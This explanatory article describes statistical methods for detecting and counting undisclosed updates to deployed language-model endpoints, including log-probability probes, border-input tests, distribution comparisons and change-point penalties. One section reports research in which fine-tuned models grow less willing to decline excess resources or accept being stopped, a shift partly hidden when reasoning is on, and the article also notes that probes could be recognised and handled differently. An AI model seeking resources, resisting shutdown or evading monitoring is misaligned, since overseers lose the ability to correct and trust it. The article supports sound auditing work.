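# Counting silent updates to deployed AI systems with change-point confidence sets

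## What does it mean to count silent updates?

Companies that sell access to AI language models can retrain a model, replace it or change the software around it while keeping the same name. A silent update is a change of this kind that the provider does not disclose to users. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, but they can keep dated records of its outputs. Change-point analysis, a branch of statistics for finding when a sequence of measurements starts to follow a different pattern, lets them estimate how many times the behaviour shifted.

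Suppose an auditor has a year of dated outputs from one such system and the provider's list of that year's updates, which has one entry in March and one in August. The auditor wants to know whether the list is complete. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes why this matters: a regulator certifies a system on one date and intends the certificate to remain valid until the system changes. If the provider changes the system without saying so, nobody can tell from its name alone whether it is still the system that was certified.

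### Endpoints, names and logs

An audit examines an endpoint, meaning one address at which one provider serves one named model. Two companies that host the same model run separate endpoints, which can behave differently. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give the example of an open model that one host serves at a stated numerical precision and another serves at an undisclosed one.

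Some model names are pinned to one fixed version, while others move, meaning that the provider points them at whatever version it currently recommends. The auto-updated names in Google Cloud's *model versions* guide always point to the latest stable model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has six dated entries for the moving name chat-latest between 5 May and 24 November 2026, so a customer who adopted the name on 5 May had the model replaced five times by 24 November without changing any code. Those changes were public, so they were not silent. Users of other moving names may have less information, since only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish a central table of which version each moving name currently points to. One name in their sample, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

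Providers promise more about pinned names. On its *Model IDs and versioning* page, Anthropic commits to leaving a pinned model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and configuration unchanged. It also warns that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change around the model, occasionally altering its behaviour slightly. From March to May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed request to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the serving configuration. The most stable of the six, a version of GPT-4o pinned to May 2024, returned 37 different codes in 11,600 responses. This is evidence of frequent changes to the serving setup, not of new weights, but it makes a pinned name worth auditing.

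Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update even when the weights stay the same. They also require that the change materially affect what users see. An auditor who works from outputs has to accept a similar condition anyway, because they can't detect a change that doesn't affect outputs.

The auditor's dated record is a behaviour log, and it can come from two sources. One is a probe, a fixed prompt that the auditor sends repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months. Because the prompt never varied, a lasting shift in the replies pointed to a change on the provider's side. The other source is ordinary traffic, such as the stored answers of a helpdesk tool. This kind of log costs nothing extra and covers real use, but the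 questions users ask also change over time. A tax helpdesk's log, for example, will look different in April whether or not the model has changed.

### K changes, K+1 segments

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on the same day. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore begins with a null test, which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model to see how much of the apparent difference is noise. For the same reason, a change-point has to be a date on which the probabilities of the possible measurements (their distribution) change, not just a date on which the outputs differ from the day before.

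Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free inference on the number of changepoints*, write this down as follows. The log holds $n$ measurements in time order, $X_1, \dots, X_n$. There are $K$ change-points at positions

$$0 < \xi_1 < \xi_2 < \dots < \xi_K < n,$$

and they cut the log into $K+1$ segments. In the simplest version, the measurements within segment $k$ are independent draws from one distribution $P_k$, and neighbouring segments have different distributions, $P_k \neq P_{k+1}$. The analyst knows neither $K$ nor the positions nor the distributions. $K$ may be zero, and it can be as large as $n-1$.

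Suppose the auditor sends 100 fixed questions a day for 365 days and records the share of answers that follow the requested format. The underlying rate is 90% up to day 80, 70% from day 81 to day 230, and 85% after that. Then $n = 365$, $K = 2$, $\xi_1 = 80$ and $\xi_2 = 230$. The recorded share also varies by a few points from day to day, but only changes in the underlying rate count toward $K$.

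Only neighbouring segments have to differ. If a provider ships an update and then withdraws it, as OpenAI did within four days with a GPT-4o update in April 2025, the log can have two change-points even though its first and last segments follow the same distribution. $K$ counts changes in the logged measurements, so two updates on the same day make at most one change-point, and an update that affects only questions the auditor never asks makes none.

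### Detecting, locating and counting

Detection means determining whether anything changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats it as a choice between two hypotheses, $\theta_0 = \theta_1$ and $\theta_0 \neq \theta_1$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the model's parameters at an earlier and a later time. Such a test is of little use to the auditor over the whole year, since the provider already admits to two changes. It would be more useful if run only on the months between the two listed dates, provided those dates are right.

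Locating changes means estimating when they happened, and a method can do this well while getting their number wrong. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) gives an example in which the true change is at position 50 and a method reports changes at 49 and 51. The Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of location error, is the largest gap between any reported change and the nearest true one, or between any true change and the nearest reported one. Here it is only one observation, even though the method reports two changes instead of one.

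Counting means determining $K$, the number of change-points in the log. Hore and Ramdas point out that a known $K$ makes locating them easier, because the analyst then only has to find the best division of the log into $K+1$ pieces. If the provider lists two updates, each accounting for at most one change-point, and $K$ is at least 3, something is missing from the list. But $K = 2$ doesn't show that the list is complete, because the listed August update may have had no visible effect on the log while an undisclosed one in May did. A count can therefore reveal an omission without any dates, but clearing the provider requires dates as well, and even then an update with no visible effect would go undetected.

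All of this concerns offline detection, in which the analyst has the complete log and can compare the weeks before and after any candidate date. A live monitor must determine each day, from the data so far, whether to raise an alarm, and its designer trades the delay before an alarm against the rate of false ones. The delay and false-alarm rate alone are not enough to work out how far a year's total of such alarms may be from $K$.

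### Four kinds of statement about K

A point estimate, written $\hat K$, is a single best guess. The auditor's method returns $\hat K = 3$ for the log, one more update than the provider listed. From this number alone, the auditor can't tell whether the evidence clearly favors 3 or is nearly tied between 2 and 3.

A lower confidence bound $L$ is a number computed from the log so that

$$\mathbb{P}(K \geq L) \geq 1-\alpha,$$

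where $\alpha$ is the error rate the auditor will tolerate, commonly 0.05. If $L = 3$, the auditor can report at 95% confidence that the log contains at least three changes and that a list of two is short. If $L = 1$, the log gives no ground for an accusation, which is different from giving the provider a clean bill.

An upper confidence bound $U$ satisfies $\mathbb{P}(K \leq U) \geq 1-\alpha$. A provider with an honest list would want a result like $U = 2$, which would mean at most two changes at 95% confidence. Upper bounds are much harder to get than lower bounds.

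A confidence set $C$ for the number of changes $K$ is a set of candidate values with $\mathbb{P}(K \in C) \geq 1-\alpha$. If the auditor obtains $\{2, 3, 4\}$, the set includes the provider's count of two but excludes zero, one, and five or more changes. The set $\{3, 4\}$ would also exclude the provider's count. One way to build a 95% confidence set is to compute a lower and an upper bound at 97.5% confidence each and keep every whole number between them. The error probabilities of the two bounds then add up to at most 5%.

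The lower bound $L = 0$ and the set $\{0, 1, \dots, n-1\}$ satisfy these definitions because they are always correct. To be useful, a method needs both the stated coverage and sets narrow enough to exclude some possible counts.

### What 95% coverage means for one log

Hore and Ramdas define coverage as a probability over the logs that might have arisen. If the same year were replayed many times, with the same updates on the same days but fresh randomness in the outputs, the auditor's method might return $\{2,3,4\}$ in one replay, $\{2,3\}$ in another and $\{3,4,5\}$ in a third. Coverage of 95% means that the set contains the true $K$ in at least 95% of the replays. Hore and Ramdas require this for every possible $K$ and every set of segment distributions that their assumptions allow, so the auditor doesn't need to know $K$ or the distributions in advance. The guarantee no longer applies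 if those assumptions fail.

The auditor has only one log, though. Its $K$ is fixed, and the set $\{2, 3, 4\}$ either contains it or doesn't, so it would be wrong to report a 95% probability that the endpoint changed two, three or four times. That probability would require a different, Bayesian calculation, which needs a starting probability for each value of $K$, perhaps from a record of how often similar endpoints change. The 95% coverage also doesn't make the middle value 3 more likely than 2 or 4.

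The 95% describes the reliability of the method. An agency that audits 200 endpoints and publishes a 95% set for each should expect at most ten wrong sets on average, but it won't know which ones are wrong. This guarantee can fail if the agency reports only endpoints selected for their results. If 100 endpoints never changed, valid 95% lower bounds could still be above zero for about five of them, and a press release that named only those five would be wrong about all of them.

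### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

Public argument about undisclosed changes grew quickly in 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had got worse. On 5 June Willison (2023), a software blogger, quoted a reply from OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick: "The API does not just change without us telling you." (The API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which customers' software reaches the models.) Kilpatrick added that the models there were static. The Decoder's *OpenAI comments on reports of GPT-4 performance loss* reports him saying that the GPT-4 model behind the API had stayed the same since mid-March, while the version inside ChatGPT was "always changing". API customers could also choose a fixed version. A passage from OpenAI's 2023 blog, preserved in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, recommends the pinned gpt-4-0314 to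 anyone who does not want gpt-4, which pointed to the latest version.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models were asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for. On an opinion survey, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. Some of the differences were shallower than they looked. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests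 rose from 52% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues also checked for noise. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey changed, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers (March) or 7.0% (June), so the change was real. It did not breach OpenAI's assurance, however, because the two versions carried different dates and, as Chauvin and colleagues remark, were explicitly not the same. Kilpatrick's statement amounts to claiming that $K = 0$ under an unchanged API version, and testing that would have required a dated series of outputs from one version.

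Measurements on two dates cannot show how many updates occurred between them. If the distributions differ, at least one change occurred, but there may have been a dozen. If they agree, there may have been no updates, or an update and its reversal. The same limit applies to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compared its own October test of ChatGPT-5 through the API with another group's August results. The August results had roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones, and in October the ratio was about the reverse.

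*ChatLog* (2023) came closer to a count by scoring ChatGPT monthly. It reports two notable shifts, from March to April and from June to July, and suggests new versions in March and June with a stable stretch between. This gives a point estimate of two updates, based on a handful of scores. One score, for recognising emotions in text, rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% in September. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether the September fall was a third change or ordinary noise.

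## How do logged outputs become a series in which an update shows up?

Change-point methods work on numbers, but a language model returns text. Before estimating $K$, the auditor has to turn each day's replies into measurements $X_1, \dots, X_n$ whose distribution changes when, and only when, the system does. The choice of measurement depends on the available data. Some endpoints return the model's probabilities, but most return only text. An auditor who starts late may have only stored replies to real users.

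Most of the tools below compare two batches of outputs from different dates and test whether one distribution could have produced both. An auditor can turn such comparisons into a series in two ways. If the auditor compares each day's outputs with a fixed reference batch from the start of the year, a lasting change makes the series step up and stay up. If the auditor compares the batches on either side of each date, the series peaks around the change and then falls back. The auditor can also skip the comparison and log a raw quantity, such as the share of correct answers, which is the kind of series the definition of $K$ assumes.

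Auditors have the richest data when the model is open and they hold a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that draws one reply per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the endpoint's reply among the local ones by its probability under the copy. If both are the same model, all ranks are equally likely. Nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model, so the best data available to outside auditors are log probabilities.

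### One letter in, one token out

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A log probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with the reply. Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

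Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues send the model the letter "x" and request a single token of output. The auditor can ignore which token comes back and keep only the list of log probabilities. These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. The researchers therefore treat each log probability as a random draw and compare averages.

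Take $N$ requests from each of two periods. Let $n_{\text{tok}}$ be the number of different tokens that appear in any of the lists, and let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in the first and second period. The statistic is the mean absolute difference:

$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|.$$

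A token missing from a list gets the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher. Suppose only two tokens appear, with averages of −0.40 and −1.30 in the first week and −0.55 and −1.10 in the second. Then $S = (0.15 + 0.20)/2 = 0.175$.

Whether 0.175 is large depends on how much $S$ varies by chance, which a permutation test estimates from the same data. The analyst pools all $2N$ lists, splits them at random into two groups of $N$, recomputes $S$, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one. If nothing changed between the two dates, splitting the lists by date should be no different from splitting them at random, so a p-value below 0.05 will occur only about 5% of the time.

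A test with ten requests per period uses about 28 tokens of input and 20 of output. At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year. Longer prompts barely help. Chauvin and colleagues found that their measure of accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the shortest prompt and a 33-token one. Their explanation is that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and most other modifications shift nearly all of a model's weights, so an update also affects prompts unrelated to its purpose.

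The method can miss some updates. A provider could shorten replies by making the model more likely to stop early, which might not affect the first token. It could also recognise the probe and handle it differently from other requests. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which ended one-token probes by that route. An observer also cannot tell from a shift in $S$ alone whether the model or the server software changed.

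### Prompts on which two tokens tie

For endpoints that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). The method uses what the paper calls border inputs, which are prompts where two or more candidates for the first token have practically the same logit.

They are useful because of temperature, a setting $T$ that divides the logits before they become probabilities. Token $i$ with logit $z_i$ has probability

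$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

so as $T$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, or divides equally among tokens that tie for it. If two tokens lead the rest and their logits differ by $\delta$, the leader has probability $1/(1+e^{-\delta/T})$. Suppose a small change to the weights turns an exact tie into a gap of $\delta = 0.05$. At $T = 1$ the leader's probability moves from 50% to 51.2%, and the auditor would need more than ten thousand samples to find that reliably. At $T = 0.01$ it moves from 50% to 99.3%, and a handful of samples will do. On an ordinary prompt, where one token already leads by a wide margin, a low temperature has the opposite effect: the same token comes back every time, before and after the change.

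The paper proves a general version of this. For small changes, the error rate of the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^\top J_z^\top \Sigma\, J_z h,$$

where $h$ is the direction in which the weights move, $J_z$ describes how the logits respond to the weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token draw. With one leading token, $\Sigma$ shrinks towards zero faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and the ratio vanishes. With two or more tied leaders, $\Sigma$ does not shrink to zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. This holds for almost every direction $h$, which means that the auditor doesn't need to know the weights or guess what kind of update to expect.

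Logits are real numbers, so exact ties should be extremely rare. The paper attributes their frequency in practice to rounding and to the same server fluctuations that disturb log probabilities. To find them, B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. With 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, this found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts and including models that reason before answering raised the figure to 78%. B3IT then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check samples five prompts a few times each (three in the paper's main setup). The basic rule compares supports, the sets of tokens that appeared, and B3IT reports a change if any token is in only one of the two sets.

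Once an update has broken a tie, the prompt has a single leading token and, by the paper's theorem, is nearly useless for finding the next small update. This problem does not arise with log probabilities. An auditor counting changes therefore has to find new border inputs and start a new reference after each change. Border inputs from other models won't help, because they are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for the model being audited (the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.07).

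Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than the trend at very low temperatures would predict, and has no explanation for this. The theorem describes the limit as temperature approaches zero, so it does not cover this case. Comparisons remain valid if the auditor always uses the same temperature.

### Comparing whole responses

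An update might leave the first token alone and change the rest of the reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare complete replies with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a similarity function $k$ for pairs of replies. Theirs is zero for replies to different prompts, and for replies to the same prompt it counts the positions at which both have the same token. With $z, z'$ drawn from the earlier period and $w, w'$ from the later one,

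$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,w)].$$

If the model has not changed, replies from different periods are as similar as replies from the same period, and the three terms cancel. If it has changed, replies from different periods tend to be less similar, and the result is positive. The p-value again comes from a permutation test.

The main experiments used 25 prompts, each containing a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The model continued each snippet for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4% for watermarked models and quantised ones, whose weights are stored less precisely. Power was much lower for the mildest alteration, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. After a single pass of fine-tuning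 on about 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. An audit of one live endpoint cost less than a dollar.

Counting matches position by position is a compromise. A test that counted only identical replies could in principle detect any difference, but 50-token replies at temperature 1 almost never repeat, so it would have almost no matches to count. Matching by position avoids this problem but misses some differences. For example, a model might answer "yes sir" half the time and "no madam" half the time, then after an update answer "yes madam" and "no sir" equally often. Each position still has the same mix of words, so the MMD is zero, even though none of the new replies matches an old one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish every pair of distributions,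 and rely on experiments to show that common modifications do change its value.

The MMD is an estimate of distance as well as a test, so an auditor can compute it against a fixed reference each week and log the value. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) takes a similar approach with the energy distance, a related quantity. It accumulates evidence over successive rounds and divides an endpoint's history into stability periods and change events, which correspond closely to segments and change-points.

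### Benchmark scores and text features

A fall in benchmark accuracy is easier for users to interpret than a shift in the log probabilities after "x". Chauvin and colleagues compared their own method with a baseline that uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The baseline's statistic is the absolute difference in accuracy on each question, averaged over all the questions. Comparing total scores would miss an update that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others.

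The drawback is cost. Asking all 100 questions once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices costs $332 a year, mostly for input, since each question is far longer than its one-letter answer. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project, DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

All of these methods need fixed prompts. If the log contains only ordinary traffic, the auditor can still compute features of the text, such as its length or sentiment, and compare their distributions with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves,

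$$D = \max_x \left| F_1(x) - F_2(x) \right|,$$

where $F_1(x)$ is the share of earlier replies whose feature value is at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share for later replies. If 40% of replies had at most 100 words in March and 65% did in June, $D$ is at least 0.25. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industrial monitoring tools have settled on it for continuous measurements.

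In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested whether text features such as word count could reveal a change of model. They used fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by five OpenAI models, most of which OpenAI has since retired. They first compared each model with itself and correctly found no difference. Then they mixed texts from one model and its successor, to imitate an update that arrives while the auditor is still collecting. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count alone was enough to distinguish mixtures 97% of the time when the successor's share differed by 3 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point difference took 22,000 texts and worked 84% of the time. Several features more elaborate than word count did worse.

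These large sample sizes apply to mixtures. A complete switch from one model to the other moved the distribution of perplexity (how surprising a text is to a reference model) by $D = 0.365$. With 100 texts on each side, the usual 5% threshold for $D$ is about 0.19, so a switch of that size would be detectable in quite a small log. The harder problem is that no text feature distinguishes an update from a change in what users ask.

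### How small a change can each method find?

To compare methods on equal terms, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that takes an open model and produces 58 altered versions of it. The alterations are fine-tuning on 1 to 512 single examples, LoRA fine-tuning (a lighter variant that trains a few small added matrices), adding random noise to the weights, and pruning, which sets a fraction of the weights to zero. Each type of alteration varies in strength, and the weakest barely change the model. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants.

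The score is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a comparison involving a changed model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original model with itself. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* later ran an extended version of this evaluation on nine models, adding weaker alterations and using 50 reference samples per prompt.

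| Set-up | Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, 5 models | Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| First paper, 5 models | Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| First paper, 5 models | Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Second paper, 9 models | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.2 |
| Second paper, 9 models | Model equality testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

Scores from the two set-ups can't be compared directly because the models, alterations and sample sizes differ. The costs also cover different request rates. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a ten-request batch takes ten hours to collect, while B3IT's $2.2 works out to the price of 15 requests an hour. Within the first set-up, the 95% intervals for log probabilities (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra benchmark (0.802 to 0.944) overlap widely. Lower cost and better detection of the smallest changes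 are stronger reasons to prefer log probabilities than the difference in scores. With an AUC of 0.9 as a rough threshold for detection, log probability tracking still detected pruning of one weight in 1,024, while the benchmark needed one in 16 to be pruned and model equality testing needed half.

Model equality testing looks much weaker here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, mostly because TinyChange contains many alterations far milder than quantisation or a watermark, and because its fine-tuning examples were deliberately close to what the models already produce.

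LoRA updates were hard to detect with every method. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. After one step, the weights had moved $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ with LoRA and $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ with full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 3,000. After 256 steps the ratio was still 250. They attribute the gap to LoRA's low-rank updates (rank 8 in this case), because the best rank-8 approximation to a full update is always smaller than the update itself. If the full update has singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, its size is $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, and the approximation keeps only the first eight terms of the sum.

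The direction of this argument is right, but the argument doesn't seem to account for ratios in the hundreds or thousands. The eight largest terms make up at least an average share of the total, so for a matrix with 896 singular values (the width of this model), the approximation keeps at least $\sqrt{8/896}$, or about 9%, of the full size. Rank alone therefore explains a factor of at most 11 within any one matrix. It probably also matters that LoRA altered only the attention layers and that both kinds of fine-tuning used the same very low learning rate of $10^{-6}$. A provider that trains with LoRA at a higher rate, or on more data, could produce a change that is easy to find.

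An AUC is also a poor predictor of how a monitor will perform over a year, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones at which half of the unchanged comparisons would raise an alarm. A daily monitor has to use a strict threshold, and two methods with the same AUC can perform very differently at such a threshold.

### Measuring behaviour with a stated resolution

The most sensitive methods also detect changes that no user would notice. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) found that running a model at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision made no measurable difference to the judged quality of its output, down to a resolution of ±0.3 points. Gao and colleagues' test, however, detects 4-bit quantisation well. A provider that quantised a model mid-year would thus add one to $K$ in a log of token-by-token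 comparisons and perhaps nothing in a log of quality ratings. Both counts would be correct, because $K$ counts changes in the measurements logged.

In October 2026 Kaplan adapted the same approach to safety-related behaviour. Thirty base questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, test whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task requires. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. A second language model labels each reply as aligned or not. Kaplan measures the share of replies labelled aligned and defines drift as the difference in that share between two versions.

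Kaplan ran the null test, which compares an unchanged model with itself, on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The tested models produced most of the noise, and the labelling model produced 2 to 16% of it. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better labeller would.

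To calibrate the instrument with changes of known strength, Kaplan next fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers (the "dose") from none to all. Kaplan gives the instrument's resolution as the size of drift it has an 80% chance of detecting with a 5% false-alarm rate on unchanged comparisons, which equals 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less consistently. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

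An auditor can make the same calculation for a log, where the length of a change matters as well as its size. The detectability floor is the smallest and shortest change that a given log and method can reliably find. If an auditor sends 100 fixed questions a day and 90% of the answers follow the requested format, one day's share has a standard error of about 3 points. If the date of the change is known and the days are independent, the floor for comparing $m$ days before the change with $m$ days after it is $2.8 \times 3 \times \sqrt{2/m}$ points. The floor is about 12 points for a change that lasts one day, 4.5 for a week and 2.2 for a month. It is higher if the date is unknown.

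Kaplan's main result is that a large change can still stay below the floor. One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out step-by-step reasoning before it answers, and a setting turns this off. The table gives the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
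| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a dose of 75%, a log collected with reasoning on would show no change, even though the model had changed enough to lose 30 points with reasoning off. In a separate run at that dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. The auditor should therefore log both modes as separate series. If a provider shortens the default reasoning to save money, an old change in the weights can also appear in the log long after it was made.

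Kaplan did not test closed models or real provider updates, so the size of the hidden drift may not carry over to commercial systems. Readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, a difference as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect at its best. This probably matters for any log, because an endpoint that moves to different servers could show a shift of that size without any update to the model.

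### Why alarms do not add up to a count

Running one of these tests every day and counting the alarms does not give a reliable count of updates. If the endpoint never changes and the auditor tests at the 5% level each day, the expected number of false alarms in a year is $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$. Subtracting 18 from the total does not fix the count, because the number of false alarms varies. If the tests are independent, a year without changes will usually produce between 10 and 27 alarms, so two or three real changes could not be distinguished from that variation. Correlated measurements can make the problem worse.

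B3IT's basic rule would do much worse. If $k$ tokens tie, and the auditor has $n_1$ reference samples and $n_2$ new ones, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* bounds the probability of a false alarm on one prompt by

$$k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}.$$

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the first term is negligible and the second is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. The bound is nearly exact here, because the three new samples all return the same token a quarter of the time, and the other token then appears to have vanished. If the auditor checks five independent prompts each day and reports a change whenever any shows a mismatch, an unchanged endpoint triggers a false alarm on $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%, of days. Taking ten new samples per prompt would cut the false-alarm rate per prompt to about 0.2%, at more than three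 times the cost.

For live monitoring, the paper used a different rule. It measured a distance between the reference and new token frequencies, averaged it over the prompts, and reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. This removes isolated false alarms, but it also misses any change that the provider reverses within four days.

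Chauvin and colleagues were similarly cautious with log probabilities. For each hour, they compared the 24 samples before with the 24 after, and flagged a change only if $S$ exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was also above 1.0. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They chose these thresholds because they had no confirmed list of changes to calibrate against. The 37 suspected changes they found may therefore leave out smaller changes that the method can detect in the laboratory, where it often detected a single step of fine-tuning.

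In addition to false alarms, one real change can set off many alarms. If an update on day 81 permanently shifts the outputs and the auditor compares each day with January, the daily tests may raise as many as 285 alarms by the end of December. Comparing adjacent windows shortens the run of alarms but does not eliminate it, because a change stays inside two windows spanning 48 hours for two days of hourly tests.

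A stricter threshold helps only with false alarms. Testing each day at $0.05/365$ keeps the probability of any false alarm in the year below 5%, but it raises the smallest detectable shift by about two-thirds, from 2.8 standard errors to 4.65. Smaller updates then go unnoticed, and a large one can still trigger a run of alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a monitor's output as an alarm time, which suits an operator deciding when to investigate. To count updates, the auditor should keep the measurements themselves, because the auditor cannot tell from the alarms alone whether the level before an alarm differed from the level after it.

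## How do the usual methods settle on one number of changes?

Adding another change to a segmented log can always improve the fit, whether or not the change is real. With a change after every day, each segment holds one measurement and the fit is perfect. Choosing $K$ by fit alone would therefore always give the largest value allowed. The usual methods avoid this by penalising each change, stopping when the next change improves the fit too little, or testing each candidate $K$ on data left out of the fitting.

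An example with twelve daily scores shows how these methods work and where they disagree. Suppose the first four scores are 0, the next four are 3 and the last four are 0 again, because the provider shipped an update and then rolled it back. The true number of changes, $K$, is 2. The daily noise has variance 1, but to keep the arithmetic simple, each score equals its mean.

### A penalty for each change

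Penalised likelihood chooses the number and positions of the changes that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \mathcal{C}(\text{segment } k) + \beta K,$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ measures how badly a segment fits and $\beta$ is the penalty for one change. A common choice for $\mathcal{C}$ is twice the negative log-likelihood. For normal noise with variance 1 this comes down to the misfit, which is the sum of squared distances between the scores and their segment's mean.

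With no change, the mean of all twelve scores is 1. Eight scores miss it by 1 and four by 2, so the misfit is $8 + 16 = 24$. A single change fits best after day 4 or, equally well, after day 8. With the change after day 4, the first four scores fit perfectly and the other eight each miss their mean of 1.5 by 1.5, so the misfit is $8 \times 2.25 = 18$. Two changes, after days 4 and 8, reduce the misfit to 0. For each change, the table adds a penalty of either $2\log 12$, about 4.97, or $3\log 12$, about 7.45, with natural logarithms.

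| Changes | Misfit | Total at 4.97 per change | Total at 7.45 per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| 1 | 18 | 22.97 | 25.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.94 | 14.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.91 | 22.36 |

Two changes give the lowest total under both penalties, and would do so under any penalty below 12.

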